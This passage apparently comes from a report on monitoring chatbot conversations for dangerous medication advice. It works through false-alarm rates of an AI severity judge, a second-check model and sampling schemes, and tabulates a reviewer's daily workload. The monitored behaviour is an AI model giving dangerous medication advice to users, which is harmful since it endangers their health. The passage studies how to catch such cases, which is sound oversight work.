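False alarms limit how many of these methods a team can use at once. The 100,000 weekly conversations come to about 14,300 a day, including five or six medication cases. Suppose a severity judge catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It would produce about 147 flags a day, of which fewer than five would be real, and reading them all would take 4.9 hours at two minutes each. The false alarm rate would be 97%, while Chen and colleagues called a rate of 11% "notably high".

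A second model could check the flags, as in Transluce's study. If it removed 90% of the false flags and 15% of the real ones, the reviewer would have time for other reading. The table assumes that all forty weekly cases are among 20,000 conversations that a clustering algorithm left out as noise, which is the most favorable assumption for reading that group.

| What the reviewer reads | Transcripts a day | Hours | Medication cases a day |
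|---|---|---|---|
| Severity flags that pass the second check | 18 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Sample of the four health topics | 60 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Sample of the noise group | 60 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of everything | 30 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 168 | 5.6 | |

This is about a day's work for one person. The severity flags look like by far the best use of the time, but only because the judge correctly flags the advice as dangerous in 80% of cases. If it flagged only 5%, the flags would contain about 0.24 cases a day, or one every four days, the same as the sample of health topics.
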